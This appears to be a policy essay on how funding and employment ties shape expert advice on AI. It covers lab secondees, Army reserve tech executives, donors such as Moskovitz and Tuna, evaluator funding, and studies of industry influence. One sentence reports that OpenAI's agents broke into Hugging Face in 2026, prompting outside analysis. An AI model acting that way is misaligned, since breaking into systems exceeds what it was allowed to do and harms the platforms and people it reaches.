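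Critics object to the money behind CSET. Open Philanthropy gave the center $97 million between 2019 and 2021, almost all of its funding. Most of Open Philanthropy's money came from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. Moskovitz was a major investor in Anthropic's first funding round, in early 2021, around the time Matheny and Buchanan entered the White House. Buchanan later helped design limits on exports of advanced chips to China, and in 2025 Anthropic urged the Trump administration to keep such controls.

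In 2024 Republican senator Ted Cruz wrote to federal agencies that large AI companies were using such placements to influence policy "from the inside" and hold back competitors, and he named Moskovitz. Buchanan told the Examiner that he had followed every legal and ethics rule and "answered only to President Biden and the senior White House staff". He added that Congress wrote the Act to bring technical academics into government, and that Trump had also used it to hire AI experts.

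The payroll documents weaken the charge, because the government covered Buchanan's pay. He still had a job to return to at a center that depended on one donor. But to favor Anthropic for that reason, he would have had to shape national policy around that donor's private stake in a company only months old when he started. The chip controls also helped every US lab that worried about Chinese competition, and CSET researchers had argued for controls on chip-making equipment in 2019, before Anthropic existed.

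A weaker version of Cruz's complaint is more convincing. A center with $97 million can employ dozens of experts to lend to agencies. Experts with a different view of AI may not have an employer that can spare them. A donor can therefore affect which opinions are available to the government by funding people who already agree with it, without instructing anyone. The same would be true of a donor who thought the dangers of AI were exaggerated.

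### US Tech Force

The Trump administration has asked companies directly for their staff. In December 2025 it launched US Tech Force, mainly to hire early-career engineers for two years. The administration had pushed more than 20,000 technologists out of government that year, according to Nextgov/FCW's *DOJ clears the way for government to hire technologists* (2026). The program also seeks more than 100 managers from partner companies, including Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI, Palantir and xAI. These managers take leave from their companies, become full-time federal employees and can later return to their old jobs. They don't have to sell their shares, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Trump admin launches US Tech Force to recruit temporary workers* (2025).

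Employees on leave may keep vesting shares, which could look like outside pay for government work. The Justice Department's *Application of 18 U.S.C. § 209* (Office of Legal Counsel, March 3, 2026) concluded that the vesting doesn't in itself break the law, because the employee earned the shares earlier. The ban on outside pay applies only if there is "an intentional, direct link" between the payment and the government service.

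The office looks for such a link by asking six questions. The answers below rest largely on facts that OPM told the lawyers to assume.

| Question | Answer for a typical Tech Force manager |
|---|---|
| Does the company have substantial dealings with the agency? | It has a contract, but probably a small one for both sides |
| Can the employee influence the government on the company's behalf? | Unlikely, given a technical post and recusal |
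| Does the company say it is paying for government service? | No, and it will expressly deny this |
| Do the circumstances suggest another motive? | Yes, to reward past work and keep the employee |
| Do people outside government get the same benefit? | Yes, if those on other kinds of leave also keep vesting |
| Is the payment unrelated to government service? | Yes, the company fixed the schedule beforehand |

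The sums can be large. In the lawyers' example, a company grants shares in December 2024 that vest in equal quarterly installments over three years, and the employee spends 2026 in government. If the grant is worth $1.2 million, $400,000 of it vests during that year, more than twice the top of the ordinary federal pay scale. Another $400,000 vests in 2027, but only if the employee still works for the company.

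The legal argument is reasonable, since the ban depends on why a company pays. But the conflict of interest remains, because the manager has a stake in the company's share price and depends on keeping the job there. OPM asked the lawyers to assume that managers would recuse themselves from anything affecting their company. Richard Painter, an ethics lawyer in George W. Bush's White House, told Nextgov/FCW that this was the danger, and that he would never have allowed someone with AI stock to advise on AI.

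Recusal could keep secondees out of much of their work, because one of the program's aims is to bring AI into government. A manager on leave from OpenAI would have to step aside whenever an agency considered OpenAI's models, and one from Nvidia might have to step aside from most AI projects, since so many models run on Nvidia's chips. Scott Kupor, OPM's director, has promised to keep company staff out of procurement decisions, according to Fortune (2026). But an engineer can still affect procurement by building a system around one company's model, which makes it harder for the agency to buy another company's.

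The Justice Department's opinion covers only standard share packages at large, publicly traded companies, and leaves out top executives and start-ups. OpenAI was still private in March 2026, so it is unclear how far the opinion protects its staff. New shares granted during the government job could break the law, and so could a discretionary award made around the time the company nominates the employee. The lawyers advised companies to finish any such awards before they start choosing whom to nominate.

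Kupor (2026), in *Pounding the Rock at OPM*, argues that nearly everyone the government would want from the private sector has deferred pay, and that asking them to give it up would be unworkable. Collin Burns's case supports this argument. A Tech Force manager risks much less than Burns did, but keeps the financial stake that Burns reportedly gave up. Kupor, a former partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, plans more exchange programs on the same legal basis.

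OPM told the Justice Department that Tech Force staff would work on separate technical projects and not make policy. In June 2026, however, the Pentagon advertised access to "policymaking and national-scale impact" to recruits for its War Force (Tucker 2026, *Pentagon recruiting new tech talent for AI implementation*). War Force is part of Tech Force (Graham 2026, *Pentagon launches ‘War Force’ initiative to onboard tech talent*). The offer was aimed at young recruits, who generally have no company to return to. But OPM says partner companies have agreed to help Tech Force alumni find private-sector work, so these recruits also have some reason to please those companies.

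About 500 Tech Force engineers were at work by November 17, 2026, half the goal for the first group, according to FedScoop's *Scott Kupor says OPM has 500 Tech Force engineers* (2026). Kupor's figure doesn't separate managers on leave from other recruits.

### Detachment 201

The US Army lets technology executives serve without leaving their companies. In June 2025 it made four of them lieutenant colonels in a new reserve unit, Detachment 201. They were Shyam Sankar of Palantir, Andrew Bosworth of Meta, Kevin Weil of OpenAI and Bob McGrew, a former OpenAI research chief who was advising another AI company, Thinking Machines Lab. Members sign up for eight years and serve at least 112 hours a year, according to Task & Purpose's *Army commissions 3 more tech executives as Navy plans to follow suit* (2026). That is about 5% of a full-time working year.

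Army pay hardly matters to people in this position. The Military.com article *Tech Executives Commissioned as Senior Army Officers Won't Recuse Themselves* (2025) reports the pay as roughly $10,000 a year, and Sankar promised to give his away. He had sold $367.9 million of Palantir stock the year before. Palantir had a $759 million Army contract for AI development, and OpenAI announced a $200 million defense contract within days of the swearing-in.

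The article reported that the four would not recuse themselves from their companies' business with the Defense Department. An Army spokesman said only that they wouldn't make purchasing decisions. Nearly all of the almost two dozen officials, analysts and congressional aides interviewed criticised how the Army had introduced the unit, though they strongly supported putting technical experts in uniform. In July 2025 the Democracy Defenders Fund, a political action committee, asked the Pentagon's inspector general to investigate, according to MeriTalk.

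When three more executives joined in June 2026, the Army described much stricter rules. A spokesman told DefenseScoop (*Army commissions 3 more tech executives into Detachment 201*, 2026) that recusal was mandatory in any matter affecting a member's financial interests. Members file confidential financial disclosures, lawyers review each task, and the law bars members from taking part in choosing vendors. The Army's chief technology officer said Sankar couldn't work on AI programs in his reserve role but had been helpful with managing talent.

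If the Army applies this rule strictly, it loses Sankar's advice on the subject he probably knows best. The rule may be harder to apply to general strategy. The U.S. Army's *Army commissions second cohort of tech executives into Executive Innovation Corps* (2026) says the first group worked on "foundational strategies for autonomous systems". Advice to buy more autonomous systems helps every company that sells them, even if no vendor is named. Because disclosures are confidential, outsiders also can't check which tasks a member should have avoided.

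Army Secretary Dan Driscoll, who swore in the second group, took a job at OpenAI two months after resigning (Rogelberg, 2026, *OpenAI’s hiring of former Army Secretary just 2 months after Pentagon resignation*).

### Company employees who do the regulator's checks

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must confirm that new aircraft meet safety rules, but it authorises some of the manufacturers' engineers, called designees, to make many of the findings on its behalf while they remain in their company jobs. The FAA's acting head told the Senate in 2019 that doing everything itself would take about 10,000 more employees and another $1.8 billion.

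Under an older system, the FAA picked individual designees, who dealt directly with its engineers. By the time Boeing was developing the 737 MAX, it picked the designees itself, and they reported to its managers. Boeing had about 1,500 people in this program, and an FAA office of about 45 oversaw them.

Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people in total. Each time, a faulty sensor reading led flight control software called MCAS to push the nose down repeatedly. A US House committee reported in 2020 that a Boeing test pilot in a simulator had taken more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated wrongly, and had judged the result catastrophic. Some Boeing designees knew about the test, but the company didn't tell the FAA.

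The committee also obtained a 2016 Boeing survey in which 39% of the designees who responded had perceived undue pressure and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. These figures don't show how often pressure changed a finding, and people who felt pressured may have been more likely to respond. But an international panel of aviation regulators separately found signs of undue pressure on Boeing's designees in 2019.

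The inquiries disagreed about whether delegation was at fault. The international panel thought delegation needn't compromise safety if the FAA stayed closely involved, and an advisory committee to the US transport secretary defended the delegation system in 2020. The House committee found cases in which FAA managers had sided with Boeing against the FAA's own specialists, so putting every checker on the public payroll would not have been enough. The FAA's engineers also didn't fully understand MCAS, partly because Boeing hadn't told them how much more powerful it had made MCAS during development.

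Delegation would probably be riskier in AI than in aviation. An aircraft designee checks a design against detailed standards developed over decades, so another engineer can often spot a bad finding. A lab employee who certified a frontier model for the government would have few agreed standards to apply. If the employee accepted a worrying test result, an official might struggle to tell whether this was a reasonable judgement or a favor to the lab.

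A law Congress passed in December 2020 requires the FAA to approve each designee and lets it fine companies that interfere with designees' work. Boeing also reorganised its program so that ordinary managers had less power over designees. In 2024 an expert panel ordered by Congress found that the reorganisation had reduced opportunities for retaliation, but that Boeing could still punish designees through salary decisions and the rankings it uses to decide whom to furlough first.

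## Funding of experts outside the companies

A government that doesn't want to rely on lab employees can turn to university researchers, think tanks, independent evaluators or its own safety institute. Some of these experts depend on a lab for money, computing power or access to its models, even if they own no shares in it. Others depend on donations from people who made their fortunes in AI.

### Grants, credits, joint posts and contracts

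AI companies pay for some outside research on the dangers of their own products. In December 2023 OpenAI and Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, announced $10 million in grants for research on controlling AI systems smarter than people. Academic labs, nonprofits and individuals could apply for between $100,000 and $2 million. AI companies also give researchers computing credits and free use of their models. Academics have so little computing power of their own that a project may be impossible without the credits.

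Public bodies also accept this kind of help. In July 2025 Britain's AI Security Institute launched the Alignment Project, a £15 million fund for research on keeping AI systems under control. Its backers included Anthropic and Amazon Web Services, which offered up to £5 million in computing credits. OpenAI added $7.5 million in 2026. The institute also tests Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, but the fund's money goes to outside researchers, not to the testers, so any effect on the tests is probably small.

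Some academics hold posts at both a university and a company. Zico Kolter was head of the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University when he joined OpenAI's board in August 2024, and he also co-founded Gray Swan, which tests AI models for security flaws. Yann LeCun kept his chair at New York University throughout his years as Meta's chief AI scientist. This is unusual in science as a whole. *Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024* (Bosten and Kleinberg, 2025) cites a survey of 22 million articles in which fewer than 5% of authors with several affiliations combined a university with a company. When a newspaper or parliamentary committee gives only the university title, as may happen, the audience has no reason to suspect a tie to a company.

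Evaluators can also work for labs under contract. In late 2024 Epoch AI, a research group that tracks notable models, released FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. OpenAI had paid for it and could see most of the problems and answers. The contract barred Epoch from revealing this until OpenAI announced its o3 model, with a record score on FrontierMath, and some of the mathematicians who wrote the problems hadn't known who was paying. Epoch said that OpenAI had promised verbally not to train on the problems, and admitted that it should have been more open. The funding didn't stop Epoch from publishing an unfavorable result in April 2025, when the released o3 scored about 10% on Epoch's own test, far below the 25% that OpenAI had announced for an earlier version using more computing power.

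Evaluators differ widely in whose money they accept. METR refuses money from AI companies, their executives and anyone it works with directly on major risk decisions, according to Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* (2026). METR told Transformer that it is stricter in practice. Epoch accepts money from large labs. Three other AI safety nonprofits, the Center for AI Safety, FAR AI and MIRI, had no published policy on gifts from lab employees. Even METR needs the labs' permission to test models before release, and a lab that disliked one report could offer less time with the next model.

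Experts who think the dangers of AI are overblown also have funders. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank whose staff have described fears about AI as a "tech panic", lists large technology companies among its supporters. Researchers who worry more about discrimination and surveillance than about catastrophe often depend on charitable foundations. Ten of these foundations, led by the MacArthur Foundation and the Omidyar Network, pledged $500 million in October 2025 for work on making AI serve people.

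### From Anthropic shares to a White House order

The most disputed funding in AI policy comes from Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna. *Coefficient Giving's CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (Smith, 2026) reports that their fortune supplied most of the $7 billion given away by Open Philanthropy, which was renamed Coefficient Giving in November 2025. Moskovitz also attended Anthropic's board as a nonvoting observer. According to Stanford PACS, a philanthropy research center, the couple's foundation, Good Ventures, has no staff and works closely with Coefficient, which Tuna chairs.

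One branch of the chain leads to the executive order on AI that President Biden signed in October 2023:

1. Moskovitz and Tuna owned shares in Anthropic.
2. In 2023 Open Philanthropy gave more than $15 million to RAND, a large research institute, for work on AI and biosecurity. Jason Matheny, who had left the White House the year before, was RAND's chief executive.
3. RAND staff helped to draft the order, Politico reported that December. It required the developers of the largest models to tell the government about their training runs and safety tests.

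An early investor in Anthropic paid for expertise at RAND, which helped to write rules for Anthropic. It is much harder to see how the rules benefited the investor's shares, because the reporting duty applied to every developer above the same computing threshold and cost little to meet. The grant was a few percent of RAND's yearly income, most of which comes from government, and Matheny told staff that federal agencies had asked for RAND's analysis. As with Open Philanthropy's grants to CSET, the money more likely affected which experts officials could call.

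In early 2025 Moskovitz and Tuna moved their Anthropic stake, now worth billions of dollars, into a nonprofit so that they would not profit from selling it. Their spokesman would not name the nonprofit, according to a New York Times report quoted by Matrice Jacobine (2026) in *One of Anthropic’s Biggest I.P.O. Winners Feels a Bit Uneasy*. The nonprofit has more to give away when Anthropic's share price rises, so if Moskovitz and Tuna care about its causes, they still have some reason to want a high price. Outsiders can't judge how strong that reason is without knowing the causes. But Moskovitz told the Times that "Anthropic and everyone else on the frontier should slow down and stop racing", advice that would probably lower the price if the industry took it.

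Coefficient Giving's *Conflict of Interest Policy* deals mainly with its employees. Staff who recommend grants must list family, close friends, former employers and financial interests that might be relevant, and update the list at least once a year. The legal team can then bring in an independent reviewer or take the person off the grant. Staff may not trade shares in companies on a restricted list. The published summary has no equivalent rule for the donors.

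Coefficient sometimes funds for-profit companies that work on AI safety and gets equity in return. In October 2026 it committed to pass future equity of this kind straight to a charity that buys mosquito nets, so that by default neither Coefficient nor Good Ventures keeps an interest in the companies, according to the Against Malaria Foundation's *Coefficient Giving commits future equity from its AI and biosecurity investments* (2026). The charity doesn't advise anyone on AI, so it is a sensible place to put the shares. Coefficient may still have a small interest in the companies, because it is a large donor to the same charity and could give it less cash if the shares did well.

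Coefficient also funded a group that investigated an incident involving OpenAI, Anthropic's main rival. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and OpenAI brought in two outside groups to analyse what had happened. One of them, Redwood Research, had received $36 million from Coefficient the previous November. OpenAI chose Redwood itself, and by then Moskovitz and Tuna had given up their Anthropic shares, which weakens any suspicion that an Anthropic investor's money paid for the scrutiny of OpenAI.

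### Giving after Anthropic's listing

Much more money of this kind may follow. Anthropic's founders have pledged to give away 80% of their equity, a share worth $112 billion at the listing price, according to ABC News' *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (2026). That is 16 times what Coefficient has given away to date. Anthropic also plans to put 5% of its shares, worth about $75 billion at the listing valuation, into a public benefit fund, and it matches employees' gifts of equity with more shares. The lock-up will delay most of the employees' own gifts until spring 2027.

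Nan Ransohoff, an executive at the payments company Stripe, estimated in May 2026 that listings by Anthropic and OpenAI would create $370 billion of charitable assets. If the owners gave away a tenth of that each year, it would come to about $37 billion. Alexander Berger, Coefficient's chief executive, rounds this to $40 billion and compares it with four or five Gates Foundations. The estimate depends on share prices and on OpenAI's listing, and charitable pledges of this sort aren't legally binding.

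A large part of the money will go to causes other than AI. Coefficient expected to give away about $2 billion in 2026, and had committed $1 billion of that to global health programs recommended by the charity evaluator GiveWell. Coefficient and Good Ventures have promised those programs $4.5 billion over three years, according to Reid (2026), in *$3.5 Billion in Additional Commitments to GiveWell’s Recommendations for 2027–2028*. But AI safety is a small field. If the founders gave it 1% of what they have pledged, spread over ten years, it would receive $112 million a year, or about three grants the size of Redwood's.

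Some of the likely recipients are the organisations that would check Anthropic's work. Anthropic's safety policy of February 2026 recommends that large developers have independent bodies review their safety claims, and requires these bodies to have no financial interest in Anthropic. Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on the policy, pointed out that Anthropic employees "could be a major source of donations" for nonprofits that might do the reviewing. An evaluator that owns no Anthropic shares could still get most of its income from people who do.

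Stan (2026) argues in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* that independent scrutiny of AI now depends on the value of AI companies. This is right about the total amount of money, since the founders' pledge would shrink to $56 billion if the share price halved. Something similar happened when the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in 2022, and charities lost grants they had counted on from its founder, who financed work on AI risk. FTX had earlier put $500 million into Anthropic (Fortune, 2025).

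For a single evaluator, though, the share price matters less than the donors' goodwill. Suppose an evaluator gets $10 million a year in gifts from Anthropic staff, and a harsh report would lower Anthropic's share price by 2%. The evaluator would lose $200,000 a year if gifts fell in proportion to the share price, but could lose all $10 million if the report offended the donors.

Donors may also avoid groups that want to stop their employer's work. PauseAI US campaigns to halt frontier AI development, and Holly Elmore, who runs it, has accused Coefficient of refusing to fund it because Coefficient serves Anthropic's interests. She has an interest too, since her group wants the money, and a funder could turn it down for many other reasons. Transformer, which gets most of its money from Coefficient, thinks it reasonable to expect that PauseAI will receive little of the new wealth, as will groups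 that want less regulation. Evaluators and researchers whose work makes Anthropic look responsible are better placed to receive it.

### Counting ties in computing research

The three studies below measured how common company ties are in published work on computing. None measured anyone's views on AI risk.

Bosten and Kleinberg collected 58,687 papers on natural language processing, the field that produced today's language models, and labeled each author's affiliation by searching for company and university names. They counted a paper as having a conflict of interest if at least one author worked for a company. Just under 28% of all the papers met this definition, as did more than a third of those from 2024. Only 2.7% had no academic author. The share with a conflict was highest at the most prestigious conferences and lowest at specialist workshops. The method doesn't detect company grants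 to professors, and it counts company scientists who stated their employer on the first page. The organisation that runs these conferences doesn't require authors to declare conflicts, and Bosten and Kleinberg suggest adding a checkbox for this.

*Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (Gnewuch and Ruas, 2025) measured company funding by searching the acknowledgements of 49,811 papers from ten leading AI conferences for company names. The share with company funding rose from 4% in 2016 to 11% in 2020, then fell to 9% in 2022. These figures are lower bounds because authors don't always name their funders. The database also lacked NeurIPS, one of the largest conferences in the field. Of the company-funded papers from 2018 to 2022, 12% were highly cited, compared with 4% of those with other funding and 2% of those with none. This may be because companies picked better projects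 or because their money improved the projects. Gnewuch and Ruas also mention an earlier study closer to policy, in which 59% of papers on AI's ethical and social effects in top journals had an author with financial ties to a big technology company.

Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues (2026), in *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research*, compared the industry ties that authors disclosed with those they could have disclosed. They took 295 papers on social media from *Science*, *Nature*, *PNAS* and related journals, and checked public records for each author's links to Meta, X, Google or Microsoft. A link could be a job, a grant or a joint paper within the journal's disclosure period of three to five years.

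| Study | Papers | What counts as a tie | Share with a tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bosten and Kleinberg | 58,687 on language processing, 2000–2024 | An author works for a company | 28%, over a third in 2024 |
| Gnewuch and Ruas | 49,811 at ten AI conferences, 1998–2022 | Acknowledgements name company funding | 11% in 2020, 9% in 2022 |
| Bak-Coleman and colleagues | 295 on social media | Recent job, grant or joint paper with one of four companies | 20% visible in the paper, 49% in public records |

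A reader could thus have spotted a tie in one in five of the social media papers, though half of them had one. Of the 227 papers whose authors declared no competing interests, 42% had ties that the journal's rules covered. The true figure may be higher, because public records showed only 14% of the company-funded years that the researchers found on the CVs of academics who had edited such papers. But the definition of a tie is broad, and counts a researcher who once wrote a paper with a Microsoft scientist the same as one with a large grant from Meta.

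The ties were concentrated among prominent researchers. Only 21% of the 1,210 authors had ties, but those with six or more papers in these journals almost always did. Officials who look for a leading academic who studies social media will therefore tend to find one with company ties, even though most researchers in the field have none. Nobody has done the same count for academics who advise governments on AI.

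### How money can shape research without anyone lying

A company or donor can influence what experts conclude without paying anyone to say something false. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues, 2025) describes several ways this can happen. Most of them work just as well for a charity.

Funders can choose which questions researchers study. Coca-Cola paid for real research on the link between obesity and lack of exercise, which drew attention away from sugar. In the count of social media papers, company ties were unusually common in work on why users share false news and unusually rare in work on how platforms behave, though researchers with ties may have preferred the first topic. In AI, a lab might pay for studies of how criminals misuse its models but not of whether it should build stronger ones. A donor who fears that AI will escape human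 control might fund research on that risk but not on discrimination, and every resulting paper could still be accurate.

Funders can greatly affect what a field publishes by choosing whom to fund, even if they never interfere with the work. Suppose 100 researchers each publish one paper a year, and half use methods that tend to find harm while the other half use methods that tend not to. A company funds 20 researchers in the second group, which lets each of them publish two papers a year. The field now produces 70 reassuring papers and 50 worrying ones, although nobody has changed their mind. If universities promote people for publishing more, the 20 will also train more students. Giving the same money to 20 researchers in the first group would produce the opposite majority.

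AI companies can refuse outside experts access to their data and models, and experts who have access can lose it. In March 2024 Shayne Longpre and colleagues asked AI companies to promise not to suspend or sue people who test their models in good faith. They reported that some researchers feared losing their accounts if they ran such tests or published the results.

Small choices in analysis can also favor a funder. Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues point out that when Meta's researchers measured the benefits of Facebook for well-being, they accepted results with a p-value below 0.1. (The p-value is the chance of a result at least that strong if there were no real effect.) In studies of the 2020 US election, researchers working with Meta used a stricter test. People who left the platform were less likely to vote for Donald Trump, with a p-value of 0.015. Correcting for testing many outcomes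 at once raised the p-value to 0.076, so the researchers treated the effect as not significant, although it would have passed the looser test. The correction was good practice, so the criticism applies to the looser test in the well-being study.

Self-censorship is the hardest of these to observe, because it leaves no paper to examine. A case from 2017 shows how it might start. Barry Lynn, who led a team at the think tank New America, published a statement praising a large European antitrust fine on Google. New America had received more than $21 million from Google, Schmidt and his family's foundation. Two months after the statement, it parted with Lynn's whole team. Its president said that Lynn had not been open with colleagues and denied that Google had any part in the decision. Even if that was true, other staff who read about the case had a reason to hesitate before criticising Google.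 Similarly, if a nonprofit depends on a donor who fears AI, its staff might hesitate to write that the danger is small.

### What happened in medicine, tobacco and central banking

Researchers in other fields have compared what experts concluded with who paid them. The case closest to an expert dispute over policy concerns calcium-channel blockers, a class of heart and blood pressure drugs that some researchers in 1995 linked to heart attacks. Henry Stelfox and colleagues (1998) collected 70 articles on the controversy, sorted the authors by whether they supported the drugs, and asked them about their finances. Of the 86 authors they wrote to, 69 replied. Among supporters, 96% had financial ties to a maker of these drugs, compared with 60% of neutral authors and 37% of critics. Only two of the 70 articles had disclosed such ties.

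The main objection is that the supporters' opinions may have led to the payments. Drug makers look for speakers and advisers who already like their products, so the supporters might have held the same opinion without the money. The survey can't separate the two explanations. It does show that a financial tie was a poor guide to any one person's opinion, since more than a third of the critics had one too.

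A far larger review, by Andreas Lundh and colleagues (2017) for Cochrane, a network that assesses medical evidence, combined 75 papers comparing company-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with other studies. Sponsored studies reported favorable results on effectiveness 27% more often and favorable conclusions 34% more often. If 55% of independent studies of a drug found favorable results on effectiveness, about 70% of sponsored ones would. Standard measures of study quality didn't explain the gap. Sponsored studies were no worse at assigning patients to treatments at random, and they were better at keeping patients and doctors from knowing who got which treatment.

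Companies' preference for sponsoring drugs they expect to work can't explain all of this. Stephan Heres and colleagues (2006) gathered 42 reports of trials that compared newer antipsychotic drugs directly, most of them sponsored by companies. In 90% the overall result favored the sponsor's drug, so when rival companies tested the same two drugs, the winner often depended on who had paid, even though the drugs can't each be better than the other. Sponsors could get such results without falsifying data, by choosing a dose of the rival drug that was too low or too high, or a measure on which their own drug did well.

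Deborah Barnes and Lisa Bero (1998) found a much larger gap in a setting closer to expert advice than drug trials are. They examined 106 review articles on the health effects of passive smoking, published between 1980 and 1995, that all summarized much the same evidence. Of the 31 reviews by people with tobacco industry ties, 29 concluded that passive smoking was not harmful, compared with 10 of the other 75. When the researchers controlled for article quality, topic, year and peer review, only industry ties predicted the conclusion. The odds of a "not harmful" conclusion were 88 times as high for authors with ties.

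That figure is very imprecise, since only two reviews by people with ties went against the industry, and the plausible range runs from about 16 to 477. A bigger problem is that tobacco companies deliberately recruited sceptics, and Barnes and Bero counted taking part in some industry activities as a tie. The figure therefore includes both people persuaded by money and people recruited because they already agreed with the industry. This distinction hardly matters to an official reading such a review, because if authors with tobacco ties reach the same verdict 94% of the time, one more such verdict is almost no evidence about the effects of smoke. As far as the public record shows, AI companies haven't run a similar campaign on anything like that scale, so 88 is a poor estimate of the effect of an AI lab's research grant.

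Brian Fabo, Martina Jančoková, Elisabeth Kempf and Ľuboš Pástor (2021) studied experts who had no company backing. Central banks bought huge quantities of bonds after the 2008 financial crisis to support the economy, and their own economists then assessed whether this had worked. The researchers compared 54 studies of the policy in the United States, Britain and the euro area. Central bank economists reported larger effects on output and prices than university economists did, and described the policy in more positive language. Nearly all of the central bank papers found a statistically significant effect on output, compared with about half of the academic papers. Central bank economists who reported larger effects on output also had better careers afterwards.

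Central bankers may be right. They know the policy in detail and often have better models, while academics can build a reputation by attacking an official view. With only 54 studies, a few unusual papers could also shift the averages. But economists at Germany's Bundesbank, whose leaders had been sceptical of the bond purchases, tended to report smaller effects than economists at other central banks. Management's views explain that difference more easily than superior knowledge does.

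These economists had a conflict of interest whether or not they owned shares, because they worked for the institution whose policy they were judging. A government safety institute that assessed its own testing program would be in the same position, as would a charity that assessed whether the research it had funded made AI safer.

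## Whether disagreement about AI risk follows employer and money

In medicine, researchers' conclusions have tended to favor their funders. Many people in AI likewise attribute their opponents' warnings or reassurances about risk to the opponents' jobs or investments. Surveys of AI experts can partly test this assumption, because some surveys record where respondents work.

### Accusations in both directions

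Andrew Ng co-founded Google's deep learning team and now runs a fund that starts AI companies. In October 2023 he told the Australian Financial Review that some large companies would rather not compete with open-source models, which anyone can download and adapt, and were therefore "creating fear of AI leading to human extinction". The same month Yann LeCun, then at Meta, accused the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic of attempting regulatory capture. David Sacks made a version of this charge against Anthropic in 2025.

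The accusers had interests too. Ng's start-ups benefit from free models, and he joined Amazon's board in 2024. Meta was giving its models away, and Sacks had invested in AI companies.

Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the methods behind today's AI, replied to Ng that he had left Google to speak freely about the danger, which hardly fits the idea that big companies invented the danger. In July 2025 he made the opposite accusation, saying on a podcast that many people at big companies were "downplaying the risk publicly". Max Tegmark, who leads the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on AI risk, has compared the industry's lobbying with tobacco companies' long effort to delay regulation. Hinton was an early investor in Cohere, which sells language models. Tegmark's institute received a gift of cryptocurrency worth about $665 million in 2021, and its appeal to donors depends partly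 on the danger being real.

In *Anti-Regulatory AI*, Rui-Jie Yew and Brian Judge (2025) argue that safety work can help companies that want less regulation. When a lab promotes its own model tests and control methods, officials may turn from binding law to voluntary, industry-run standards. Yew and Judge also argue that companies can present privacy techniques as protection for users while using them to move data outside the scope of existing law. Their argument is about what these techniques do for a company, so it could be right even if every engineer who built them was sincere.

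Ng thinks that talk of danger helps the big labs by leading to strict rules, while Yew and Judge think that talk of safety can help them by warding off strict rules. An accuser can therefore find a selfish motive for almost anything a lab says. The theory that views follow money is useful to an official only if it predicts who will hold which view.

### Positions on California's SB 1047

In 2024 a California bill, SB 1047, gave companies and experts one concrete proposal to support or oppose. It covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. Developers would have had to write and follow a safety plan, hire outside auditors, and be able to shut a model down. The state could have sued them over catastrophic harm.

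OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill. Anthropic asked for changes and got some of them. It then told Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Elon Musk, whose company xAI was building a competing model, supported the bill. Some of this disagreement may reflect differences in business, since a company that gives its models away has less control over what happens to them. But knowing only that a company built frontier models was not enough to predict its position.

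The scientists were split as well. Hinton, LeCun and Yoshua Bengio shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honor, for closely related work, but Hinton and Bengio supported the bill and LeCun opposed it. The split matches where they worked, since only LeCun's employer would have had to comply. However, employment doesn't explain how Bengio came to his view, because he held the same university post before and after he became publicly alarmed about AI in 2023.

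Some current and former lab staff openly disagreed with their companies. In August 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo and William Saunders, who had both resigned from OpenAI, criticised its opposition to the bill in a letter. In September more than 100 current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and xAI urged Newsom to sign it. He vetoed it later that month.

The September letter is good evidence that a job at a lab doesn't silence everyone, as Jacob Coxon's resignation also suggests. It is weaker evidence of what lab staff think in general, because the companies employed many thousands of people and nobody polled those who didn't sign. Some signatories also weren't defying an employer, since they had already left or, at Anthropic and xAI, were taking a position close to that of their company or its owner.

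Some staff have also been more skeptical of AI than their employers. In 2025, Meta was spending billions of dollars on a "superintelligence" group while Yann LeCun, still its chief AI scientist, kept telling audiences that language models would never reach human-level intelligence.

### Forecasts from 339 experts

The best available check on whether forecasts follow employers is the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which regularly surveys the same people. It is run by the Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies prediction. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports the first three rounds, in which 339 experts made forecasts on topics such as test scores, driverless taxis and AI's electricity use.

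The experts were computer scientists, economists, people in the AI industry and policy researchers. The researchers compared all six pairs of these groups on each forecast that clearly implied faster or slower progress, which gave 408 comparisons. Only 32 of these, or 7.8%, showed a statistically significant difference. With the test's 5% false-positive rate, about 20 would have shown one even if the groups had held identical views.

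Murphy and colleagues regard the 32 apparent differences as close to what chance would produce. If the comparisons were independent, chance would produce that many only about 1% of the time. But the same people answered related questions, so false positives tend to cluster. The groups differ in a few small ways at most, which counts against two popular beliefs, that economists are sceptical about AI and that people in the industry expect too much of it.

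The institute ties panelists' pay to the accuracy of their forecasts, which gives an employee a reason to report what they really expect. The same person might say something different at a conference with their manager in the room.

The panel provides much less evidence about frontier labs than about the industry as a whole, because only 20 of its 76 industry respondents worked at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia. A comparison of those 20 with the 263 experts outside industry could easily miss a modest difference. To have a four in five chance of being detected, the difference would have to be large enough that a randomly chosen lab employee gave a higher forecast than a randomly chosen outsider about 68% of the time.

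Industry staff were also the least likely to take part. The institute listed 1,640 people in industry, and 57 of them (3.5%) completed a survey, compared with 96 of 881 policy researchers (11%). The other industry respondents came from elsewhere on the institute's lists. Murphy and colleagues reweighted the answers to match the observable characteristics of the people on their initial lists, and their main results held. But reweighting can't correct for people who stay away because of their views or because their company discourages them from talking.

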